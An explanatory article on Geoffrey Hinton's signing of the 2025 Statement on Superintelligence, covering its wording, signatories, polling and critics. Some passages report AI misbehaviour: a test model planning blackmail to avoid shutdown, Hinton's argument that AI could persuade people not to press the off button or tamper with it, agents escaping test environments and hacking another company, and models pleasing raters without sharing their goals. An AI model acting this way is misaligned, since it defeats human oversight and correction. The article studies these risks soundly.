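# Geoffrey Hinton's signature on the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

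## What the Statement says and who signed it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. On 22 October 2025 he was among the first signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (the Statement). The Statement is a single sentence calling for a ban on building AI that far surpasses human abilities, to last until two conditions are met.

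The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In March 2023, its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to begin a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Hinton declined to sign that letter.

### The wording

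The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

The pause proposed in 2023 had a minimum length and used GPT-4 as a benchmark. The Statement on Superintelligence instead calls for a ban that stays in force until stated conditions hold, with no minimum length or benchmark, so the ban could end in three years or never. The phrase "not lifted before" fixes only the earliest moment at which the ban could end, and nobody who signed has promised to lift it once both conditions hold. Because both are required, the ban would stay in place if scientists agreed that a design was safe but the public refused it, or if the public was enthusiastic but scientists had doubts.

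The ban applies to development, so a company that trained a superintelligent system would break it even if it kept the system on its own servers. This fits a fear of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system, since such a system could be dangerous before its release. Some news reports were imprecise about this. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", which shifts the focus from development to release. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, which would apply at a much earlier stage.

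"Will be done" is a stricter test than "can be done", because scientists might agree that a safe way to build superintelligence exists but expect a company in a hurry to skip it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles that FLI endorsed along with trade unions and religious groups, repeats the demand almost unchanged, but with "can" in place of "will". It is unclear whether the change was deliberate.

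Safety and control are separate requirements, and on a plain reading of the Statement, a system must meet both. A harmless system might be impossible to switch off, and a fully obedient one might do great harm for an owner with bad intentions.

The one-sentence Statement names no enforcing body and sets no technical threshold, such as a quantity of computing power or a test score, at which a system would count as too close to superintelligence. It also does not specify who would judge that a consensus exists or how much public support is "strong". These gaps matter most for enforcement, but they also made the Statement easier to sign, because people could support it without agreeing on the terms of a treaty.

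FLI gives its reasons in a short preamble. It acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but says that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists harms ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, to losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, to national security risks and human extinction, though someone could sign while taking only one of these seriously.

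FLI says it wants to make the opposition of a growing number of experts and well-known people "common knowledge". In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters because experts who object privately may well keep quiet if they believe their colleagues don't object. FLI took the phrase from the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), whose preamble has nearly the same wording. Hinton and Bengio both signed that statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. It said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" and proposed no policy, whereas the 2025 Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

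### Definitions in circulation

The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar. It omits "significantly" and defines superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". (The page is now dated 27 March 2026, but the launch it announces took place on 22 October 2025.) A system that beat every mathematician, programmer and lawyer, but could not run a laboratory or win over a hostile committee, might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

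Journalists' descriptions of superintelligence varied more widely than FLI's. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, wrote of outperforming "the entirety of humanity". If this means all people working together, it is a higher bar than either of FLI's. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the signatories wanted to suspend development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. That would be a much broader demand than the Statement's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, also sets a low bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

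The signatories did not agree that they were asking for a ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the proposal in the press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He said it would only make companies take proper safety precautions with a technology that, by their own account, carries a substantial risk of wiping out humanity. In the same release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "experts want to ban it". Russell's description fits the scientific condition. Regulators similarly keep medicines off the market until someone shows that they are safe, and few people call this a ban on medicine. But his description fits poorly with the condition of public consent, which is not a safety measure, and with the word "prohibition".

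### The signatories

The AI scientists on the list include Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in China. Hinton's name appears at the top of the press release, but Hardin quotes Bengio, Russell and nine other signatories in it, not Hinton. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted five Nobel laureates at the launch: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it received the 2017 Peace Prize. By the end of the month, FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the count at eight.

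The security officials who signed include Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, both from the American right, also signed. Seven former members of Congress from both parties signed, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The religious figures include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore.

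Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* set his signature against the mood in Trump's White House, where the head of science policy had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer disclosed.)

The business figures who signed include Richard Branson and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, drew many of the headlines, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt also signed. The Center for AI Safety called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That breadth is weak evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligent system, since an admiral or a duke has no special insight into the question. It is better evidence that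 opposition spans parties and professions, which is closer to what FLI set out to show.

Far fewer names come from the companies building the technology. Business Today (2025) singled out Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, as an unusual signatory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, with nobody from the corporate leadership of any of the three. It found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, although the institute's October newsletter had mentioned researchers from Meta. The only chief executive it counted was Peng Zhang of Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

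The heads of the leading American laboratories have signed other texts. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei joined the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta in signing "Pacing the Frontier", which asks for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Unlike those two texts, the Statement would stop companies from pursuing superintelligence today, which several of these companies have announced as their goal.

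### How many people signed

The total number of signatories is uncertain. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 on the day of the launch. FLI cited over 15,000 by that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of October.

After that the numbers conflict. A figure of about 120,000 was circulating by mid-November 2025, but on 4 December a panel of open letters beside the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) showed 106,385. The same panel on another of the institute's pages showed 134,015 in February 2026, and the institute still displayed that number in June. On 26 July 2026 the Statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

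On launch day, forum user plex (2025) noted in *Statement on Superintelligence* that Ekō's parallel petition seemed to involve lighter checks and to feed into the total. This does not settle why the two figures differ, because the lower one already includes 5,000 names from that petition. An out-of-date panel would normally show too few signatures, but this one exceeds the later figure by more than 62,000. Neither page explains the difference.

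FLI's procedure for checking names consists of email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that pranksters had added false names to the 2023 pause letter before its planned release, which gave FLI reason to want such a procedure. The lower signature count is safer to cite because it appears next to the text that people sign. It is still more than double the 31,810 signatures FLI shows for the 2023 pause letter.

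### The poll and the 95% claim

FLI released a poll with the Statement to show that public buy-in was lacking. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, weighted the sample to match the national population, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists the questions, which covered "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI" separately. Expert-level AI performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, while superhuman AI significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The description of superhuman AI is close to the preamble's definition of superintelligence.

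Respondents read that proponents of superhuman AI expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. They also read that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
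| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The widely quoted 64% is the sum of the 30% and the 34% in the last column. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) makes this clear in its highlights, but the press release presents the whole 64% as people who want to wait for scientific agreement on safety. Almost half of the 64% want no superhuman AI at all, a stricter position than the Statement's. These respondents would presumably accept a conditional prohibition as better than nothing, so 64% is a reasonable estimate of support for a ban under present conditions. But Bryson Gillette did not test the Statement itself. The option it offered depended on whether AI "can" be controlled, and had no condition about public consent.

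More respondents, about 73%, favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed it. On another question, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. This figure matches the other 64% by coincidence.

Tegmark said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". No poll result directly matches this claim. The figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", a group that FLI equated with supporters of the status quo. But development "through normal business processes" describes the status quo at least as well, and about 11% chose that for superhuman AI. Including those who were undecided or gave ambiguous answers, about a third of Tegmark's 95% had not opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions.

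Another result in the same survey casts doubt on the 5% figure as a measure of support for unregulated development. Bryson Gillette also asked respondents to rate several approaches separately, and 39% of those who scored low on a quiz about current AI capabilities supported unrestricted development. That group made up 15% of the sample, so the supporters in it alone amount to nearly 6% of all adults surveyed.

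Respondents who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those with high quiz scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. A later poll with a different sample and wording found a result similar to the 64%. In that March 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe.

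## Why Hinton signed after declining in 2023

FLI's press release does not quote Hinton, so the evidence for why he signed comes mostly from interviews he gave on other occasions. The closest thing to an explanation is a clip that the campaign group ControlAI circulated on 14 November 2025, about three weeks after the launch. In it, Hinton said, "If we know we can't do it safely, we should stop", and hoped that public knowledge of this would make stopping possible.

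A campaign group's excerpt is weak evidence, because the question Hinton was answering could change what "it" refers to. His sentence also calls for less than the one he had signed. He said that people should stop if they know that safety is impossible, whereas under the Statement they should stop even if they don't know whether it is possible.

### His argument about loss of control

Fortune reported in March 2026 that Hinton distinguishes the danger of "bad actors misusing AI", which is already happening, from that of "AI itself becoming a bad actor". The Statement mainly concerns the second danger. Hinton explained his reasoning about it at length in One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* on 24 July 2025, three months before he signed.

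He began by explaining that when people give an AI system a goal, it works out sub-goals for itself. A system told to get from Britain to North America, for example, will derive the goal of getting to an airport, although nobody programmed that in. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, in the newsletter mindrevolution, quotes another interview in which he applied the same logic to survival. A system that can reason will infer that it cannot finish its task if it no longer exists, so it will "create the sub-goal of continuing to exist", which on this account requires neither instinct nor consciousness.

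Hinton's evidence was a test in which researchers let a model read an engineer's emails, which revealed an affair. They then told the model that the engineer was about to turn it off and replace it with a better one. The model produced a plan to blackmail him. The result shows that a model can come up with blackmail as a way to avoid a shutdown, but because the testers supplied both the secret and the threat, it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

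Kate McCann, one of the podcast's hosts, asked whether people couldn't just turn such a system off at the wall. Hinton called this "the obvious sensible question" and noted that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had suggested a big button. But he said a more intelligent system could persuade the people in charge of the button that terrible things would happen if they pressed it. He thought AI was already about as persuasive as a person and would become much more so. The system might also interfere with the button's mechanism, because by then it would be allocating work to data centres and people would not understand what it was doing.

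From this he concluded that any AI smarter than people would be able to wipe them out, so their survival would depend on whether it wanted to. He compared the present to keeping a tiger cub, an image Nolan had reported in April (*‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, 2025). The cub is a fine pet only if its owner can be sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up.

Hinton said nobody knows how to guarantee that, because of how developers make these systems. A programmer can change what ordinary software does by editing a few lines of code. With a neural network, developers write the code that tells it how to learn, and it then learns its behaviour from data. Their control over it is therefore like a parent's control over a child. Hinton thought training on good behaviour would help a great deal, but he still saw an urgent need for research.

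He returned to this gap in a Toronto lecture in November 2026, when he discussed training models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that a system may produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. The ratings reward the answer, and raters cannot directly see the goal behind it.

Hinton also made a political argument. He told One Decision that technology companies push politicians one way, and that they claim to favour regulation but object to any actual proposal. He wanted the public to provide "a countervailing force", as it had on climate change, where public concern helped politicians stand up to the oil companies. By April 2026 he was warning a conference in Geneva that huge investments were going into persuading the public that regulation merely slows progress, as Digital Journal (2026) reported.

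He had also seen a private appeal fail. About ten years earlier, he and others had written to Britain's defence minister asking for regulation of autonomous weapons. By his account, the reply was that it was too early to worry and that such weapons might be rather useful. The Statement, by contrast, is public and anyone can sign it.

### What he said about slowing down, 2023 to July 2025

Hinton was still a vice president at Google when FLI published its pause letter in March 2023. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that when Hinton left in May, he cited his age and a change of mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence.

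He has since called the popular story that he had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". He told One Decision that he was 75, could no longer program effectively and wanted to retire, and that only the exact timing had to do with speaking about the risks at a particular meeting. Google had offered to let him stay, research safety and say what he liked, but he declined because he thought people who take a company's money inevitably censor themselves. Self-censorship may have discouraged him from signing in March 2023, though he later gave a different reason.

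In 2023, stopping AI development already seemed rational to Hinton, but he thought it unlikely to happen. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, quotes him as saying that, given the existential risk, "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further". His interview for The New Yorker's radio programme, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, has "It's Far Too Late" in its full title. In its summary, The New Yorker described him as wanting constraints on AI but unsure whether they were possible.

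Hinton was willing to sign public statements in 2023. On 30 May, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed him among the signatories of its sentence on extinction risk. He could sign that sentence without believing that anyone would slow down, because it proposed no policy.

He explained his refusal in February 2024, at an event in Toronto held by the Vector Institute, a research organisation he advises. Asked whether AI was moving too fast, he agreed that it was, but said, "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down." According to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, this was his key reason for not signing. Slowing down "is not feasible", he argued, because there is too much money in going fast. His example was OpenAI, where he thought profit had prevailed over safety even though the company's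 arrangements favoured safety. He presumably meant the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, which was reversed within days. He also said that slowing down was "not the main point", which for him was working out how to make AI benevolent.

At the same event he supported a different kind of ban. He said the most important regulation would stop developers from open-sourcing big models, or releasing them for anyone to download and modify. He compared this to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. So he didn't think all bans on AI were futile, and he was willing to ask for one that went against companies' interests.

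By July 2025 Hinton was, if anything, more pessimistic about stopping AI. "I don't think there's any chance that we'll stop the development of AI," he told the One Decision podcast. One of the hosts, Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had suggested something like a global disarmament treaty. Hinton rejected the comparison. He said nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up, while AI will do wonderful things in healthcare and education, so countries will not give it up. He also said AI is much harder to monitor, because inspectors would need access to a country's servers, and no country would expose everything else on them.

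He was more hopeful about cooperation on research. The United States and the Soviet Union had worked together to prevent nuclear war, and he thought rival countries could likewise collaborate on preventing an AI takeover, which none of them wants. He could also imagine a ban on autonomous weapons, but only after armies had used them and been appalled by the results, as they were with chemical weapons after the First World War. Waiting for a disaster to prompt a ban is little help with superintelligence if the first disaster is a takeover. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he said in October 2026, in remarks reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

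### Whether he changed his mind

Three months after dismissing any chance of stopping AI, Hinton signed a call for a prohibition. There is only weak evidence for the simplest explanation, that he changed his mind in between. He had thought since 2023 that stopping would be sensible, so he could sign without changing his mind about that. He sounds more hopeful that stopping is possible in the ControlAI clip than in the July interview. But he had also called for public pressure in July, and he may have hoped AI could be stopped without expecting it.

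Hinton's view did change over a longer period. In February 2024 he thought slowing down was beside the point, and by September 2026 he was publicly backing it. The speed of progress may explain the shift. In December 2025 he said that AI was advancing faster than he had anticipated and that humanity might not have enough time to learn how to coexist safely with superintelligence, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. But he said this after signing and did not connect it to his decision to sign.

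He may also have signed because he distinguishes superintelligence from AI in general. The pause letter would have delayed systems that might have helped doctors and teachers, while the Statement does not restrict those systems as long as they fall short of superintelligence. This difference answers his objection that AI has too many good uses to stop, but not his objection about monitoring, because an inspector looking for a secret superintelligence project would need the same access to servers. There would also still be money to be made from going fast.

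Hinton did not draw this distinction in July either. Immediately after saying that nobody would stop AI, he said that the only hope was to figure out how to develop "a super intelligent AI that is benevolent", and he seemed to assume that somebody would build a superintelligent AI regardless. The distinction makes his two decisions compatible, and he came close to stating it in 2026, but little evidence suggests that it was his reason for signing in October 2025.

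The best explanation is that he signed to shift public opinion. He had said in July that politicians "just blow with the wind" and that the public had to push them. The same hope appears in the clip, and FLI presented the Statement as a way of making opposition common knowledge. This also explains why he supported a demand he had recently thought hopeless. If politicians follow public opinion, adding a famous signature may be worthwhile even when the demand is unlikely to succeed.

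The evidence for this motive is fairly strong because what Hinton said before signing closely matches what he said afterward. The claim that he did not expect a ban has weaker support. It rests on the July interview, and the clip is mild evidence against it.

### Maternal instincts and the demand for control

In August 2025, two months before the Statement, Hinton proposed an approach to superintelligence that fits poorly with the Statement's wording. He suggested at a conference that companies give AI models "maternal instincts" to counter their tendency to seek more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). People who cannot control a much more intelligent system might still survive if it cares about them as a mother cares about her child.

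In his December interview with Zhao (2025), Hinton accepted that this idea overturns the assumption that humans must always remain in control, and he expected technology companies to resist it for that reason. He thought people may instead have to accept an intelligence that cares more about them than about itself. But the Statement requires control as well as safety, so it would seem to block the outcome Hinton hopes for, a machine that is devoted to people and that nobody could overrule.

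The conflict is smaller if the Statement's word "controllably" is read grammatically, as describing how people carry out the development. A careful project that could be halted at every stage might then qualify even if nobody could control its final product. But this reading is strained, because the Statement's preamble warns of losing control. Hinton may also have signed without agreeing with every word, as others did. thezvi noted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares, another signatory, would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

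Hinton uses the word "control" loosely, which suggests that part of the conflict is verbal. When One Decision asked him whether AI was good for the world, he answered, "If we can keep control of it, yes, otherwise no." Yet earlier in the same conversation he had put all his hope in benevolence. He seems to use "control" for any arrangement that keeps people safe, including one where the machine holds the power and uses it kindly. A baby controls its mother in this sense, because its crying gets her out of bed, but it cannot overrule her about anything that matters.

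For now the two positions lead to the same policy, because nobody knows how to build maternal instincts into a machine. They would lead to different policies if a developer claimed to have done it. Scientists would then have to decide whether the claim was true, which would be difficult for reasons Hinton himself has given.

Hinton told Zhao that a maternal AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its instincts, just as most human mothers would refuse to switch theirs off because they know it would harm the child. If he is right, an AI with slightly wrong values would presumably protect those too, and people could not correct it afterwards. Developers would have to get the values right before the system became powerful, and pleasant answers from the system would not be enough to show that they had.

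The condition of public buy-in would also be harder to meet, because voters would have to agree to permanently give up their usual ability to reverse decisions they regret.

Hinton has kept to the proposal. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* reported his warning that people are finished unless AI learns to "care about us".

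### His position in 2026

Hinton moved closer to the Statement's wording in the year after he signed it. In an interview with ABC Radio in Australia, reported on 14 September 2026, he said that most experts now expected systems smarter than humans within a decade. He said that nobody knows whether people can control such systems, and that it would be foolish to build them before someone solves that problem. He was giving uncertainty as a reason to hold back, as in the Statement but not the ControlAI clip. He also called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development "sensible", according to *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026).

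In the same interview, Hinton said that experts were estimating the odds on instinct, and that the honest range ran from well above 1% to well below 99%. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an El País interview five weeks later, has him putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 1%. That figure is hard to reconcile with his earlier range and conflicts with the 10 to 20% he has usually given. Alpañés wrote that Hinton partly regrets his life's work, and that he used to justify it with a line from Robert Oppenheimer about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet".

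On 13 October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The signatories want an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. Developers would at first have to isolate advanced models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. Reuters (2026) reports in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* that the letter followed incidents in which models had escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised other systems. A month earlier, six large American technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House that had no formal means of enforcement.

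This letter is narrower and more concrete than the Statement. It concerns systems that already exist, would let companies keep building them under supervision, and, unlike the Statement, proposes an institution. Hinton evidently sees no conflict in asking for both a prohibition on superintelligence and rules for the models that come before it. However, the oversight would face the difficulty he raised in July 2025, because outsiders cannot check that a model is isolated unless its developer gives them access.

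His sense of urgency grew during the autumn. He told the Guardian in October that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating, as Constantin reported. At the Toronto lecture in November, he said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and compared human supervision of it to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

Later that month the Channel 4 journalist Siobhan Kennedy, in her own words rather than his, placed Hinton firmly among those who want to slow AI down fast. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes him asking whether someone worried about safety should join a company like Anthropic in the hope that it gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". He was not convinced by the argument that Anthropic must press on in case China wins. But,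 as in 2024, he said that research was missing, and that people were not putting nearly enough effort into working out "how we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI".

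## Objections to the warning and to the petition

### LeCun and the dead end

Some of the best-known critics of warnings like Hinton's were not responding to the Statement. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, was Meta's chief AI scientist when the Statement appeared. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported his views alongside the launch, but he was criticizing Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn the public about AGI while building such systems himself. He also argued that people overrate large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, and that the technology is heading for a dead end.

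The accusation of dishonesty does not apply to Hinton, who left Google in 2023. LeCun's argument about a dead end is relevant to him, because if LeCun is right, nobody yet knows how to build what the Statement would prohibit. Hinton had already disagreed with LeCun in July 2025. In an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton cited attempts at blackmail by language models. These attempts show that present models can behave badly, but not that such models lead to superintelligence.

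The pace of progress is better evidence against a dead end. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe rapid improvement on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they expect it to continue. They also see a growing gap between progress on those tasks and progress on open-ended work such as research, so LeCun could still be partly right.

Supporters of the Statement had another reply, which works even if he is right. As thezvi noted, the loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so on their own view any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime. That was a good answer in October 2025, but it gets weaker as superintelligence gets closer, because the ban would then start to hold companies back.

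### Huang's charge and Hinton's answer

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton by name on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in September 2026. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of the risk, Huang said, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes him as saying that the 10% figure is "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist "doesn't make it scientific". He thought such talk could scare young people away from college. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports that he also dismisses existential fears in general.

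Huang's company profits from the race that the Statement would restrict, but that doesn't make him wrong. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that his example was Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had predicted about ten years earlier that AI would make them obsolete. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, AI is now used in nearly every area of radiology, yet there is still a shortage of radiologists, and Hinton has admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis.

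So Hinton was largely right about the technology and wrong about the profession. One failed forecast does not show that "all" of his forecasts failed, and a forecast about the coming decades cannot have failed yet. But the example still carries some weight, because Hinton moved too quickly from what a machine could do to what would happen in the world, and a forecast of AI takeover involves a similar step.

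Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October 2026. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that people who heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing "wouldn't get on the bus", as Constantin reported. He added that rogue agents communicating with each other had sounded like science fiction only a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". The Guardian reported this remark alongside an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

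Huang had discussed the same incident with Klein and saw two engineering problems: the testers needed to isolate the agents properly, and the software needed rules on which ways of reaching its objective were off limits. If laboratories say they cannot contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". This is close to Hinton's remark in the ControlAI clip that people should stop if they know they can't do it safely. But Huang would let laboratories continue until they admit failure, whereas under the Statement they could not build superintelligence until scientists agreed that it would be safe.

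Huang's figures give some reason to prefer the stricter rule. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, while most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. He expects that balance to flip and supports outside safety auditors. Until then, he is relying on companies that, by his account, put most of their effort into capability.

### What a guess of 10 to 20% means

Hinton does agree with Huang that the number is not based on any measurement. He told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", as Scribner noted, and Fortune had quoted him using the same phrase the year before. In an earlier interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he laughed and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between "naught percent and 100 percent".

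It is also unclear which event the 10 to 20% estimate refers to. Fortune reports it as the chance that AI systems take over, Constantin as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, and Scribner ties it to societal collapse. A society can collapse and leave survivors, and AI could take over and look after people, which is the outcome Hinton hopes for when he talks about maternal instincts. If some takeovers would turn out that way, extinction by takeover must be less likely than takeover itself.

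The period also varies, and a percentage means very little without one. Digital Watch reports that Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. In September 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% seemed a reasonable guess for AI killing everyone, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to work it out. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thought it might be ten or less. If the risk is the same every year, 20% over 20 years and 10% over ten years both come to about 1% a year.

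The figure is best read as a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which Hinton would bet. It can't be calculated from past cases, as a bus company's crash rate can, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. It shows that someone who knows the technology well considers the danger far from negligible and far from certain, and reading more precision into it would be a mistake. But the lack of data doesn't support a figure near zero either, since that would also be a guess.

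The bus comparison is useful because the decision barely depends on the exact risk. Most people would refuse to board at a risk of 1% or 10%, though not at one in a million. The comparison fails, however, on the consequences of refusing. Someone who skips a bus loses a few minutes, while a long delay to superintelligence might lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented. The comparison also understates the problem of consent, because a passenger chooses to board, whereas everyone would be exposed to superintelligence whether they agreed or not. This is an argument for the Statement's condition of public buy-in.

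The case for a ban depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence now, *q* the chance if they wait until the Statement's conditions hold, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the loss from waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. Hinton's guess bears on *p*, but the calculation also requires an estimate of *q*. If the ban only moved the work to a more reckless developer, *q* could be higher than *p*.

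The Statement contains no probability, and the case for it doesn't depend on Hinton's estimate. The risk only has to be more than negligible, and waiting has to reduce it. Huang's complaint that nobody has a scientific basis for the number doesn't undermine this case, because the Statement's first condition requires the scientific understanding that is missing.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will transform society but doubt that slowing it down should be the main response. They sort views of AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habit. They argue that many AI chief executives ignore the bottlenecks, and that so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing improvements in capability. The "missing quadrant"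 in their title is the view that takes both seriously, which few people hold. They were writing about the wider debate rather than the Statement, but their description of these critics fits much of the campaign behind it.

They would put the effort into reforming institutions and into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster. The outcome of the radiology forecast supports their emphasis on bottlenecks, since the profession survived the arrival of the software.

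Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hinton about what AI is. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. Hinton, who talks of "alien beings", thinks a superintelligent system could persuade or outwit the people who run institutions. If so, resilience would fail in the worst case, because nobody would be left in a position to recover.

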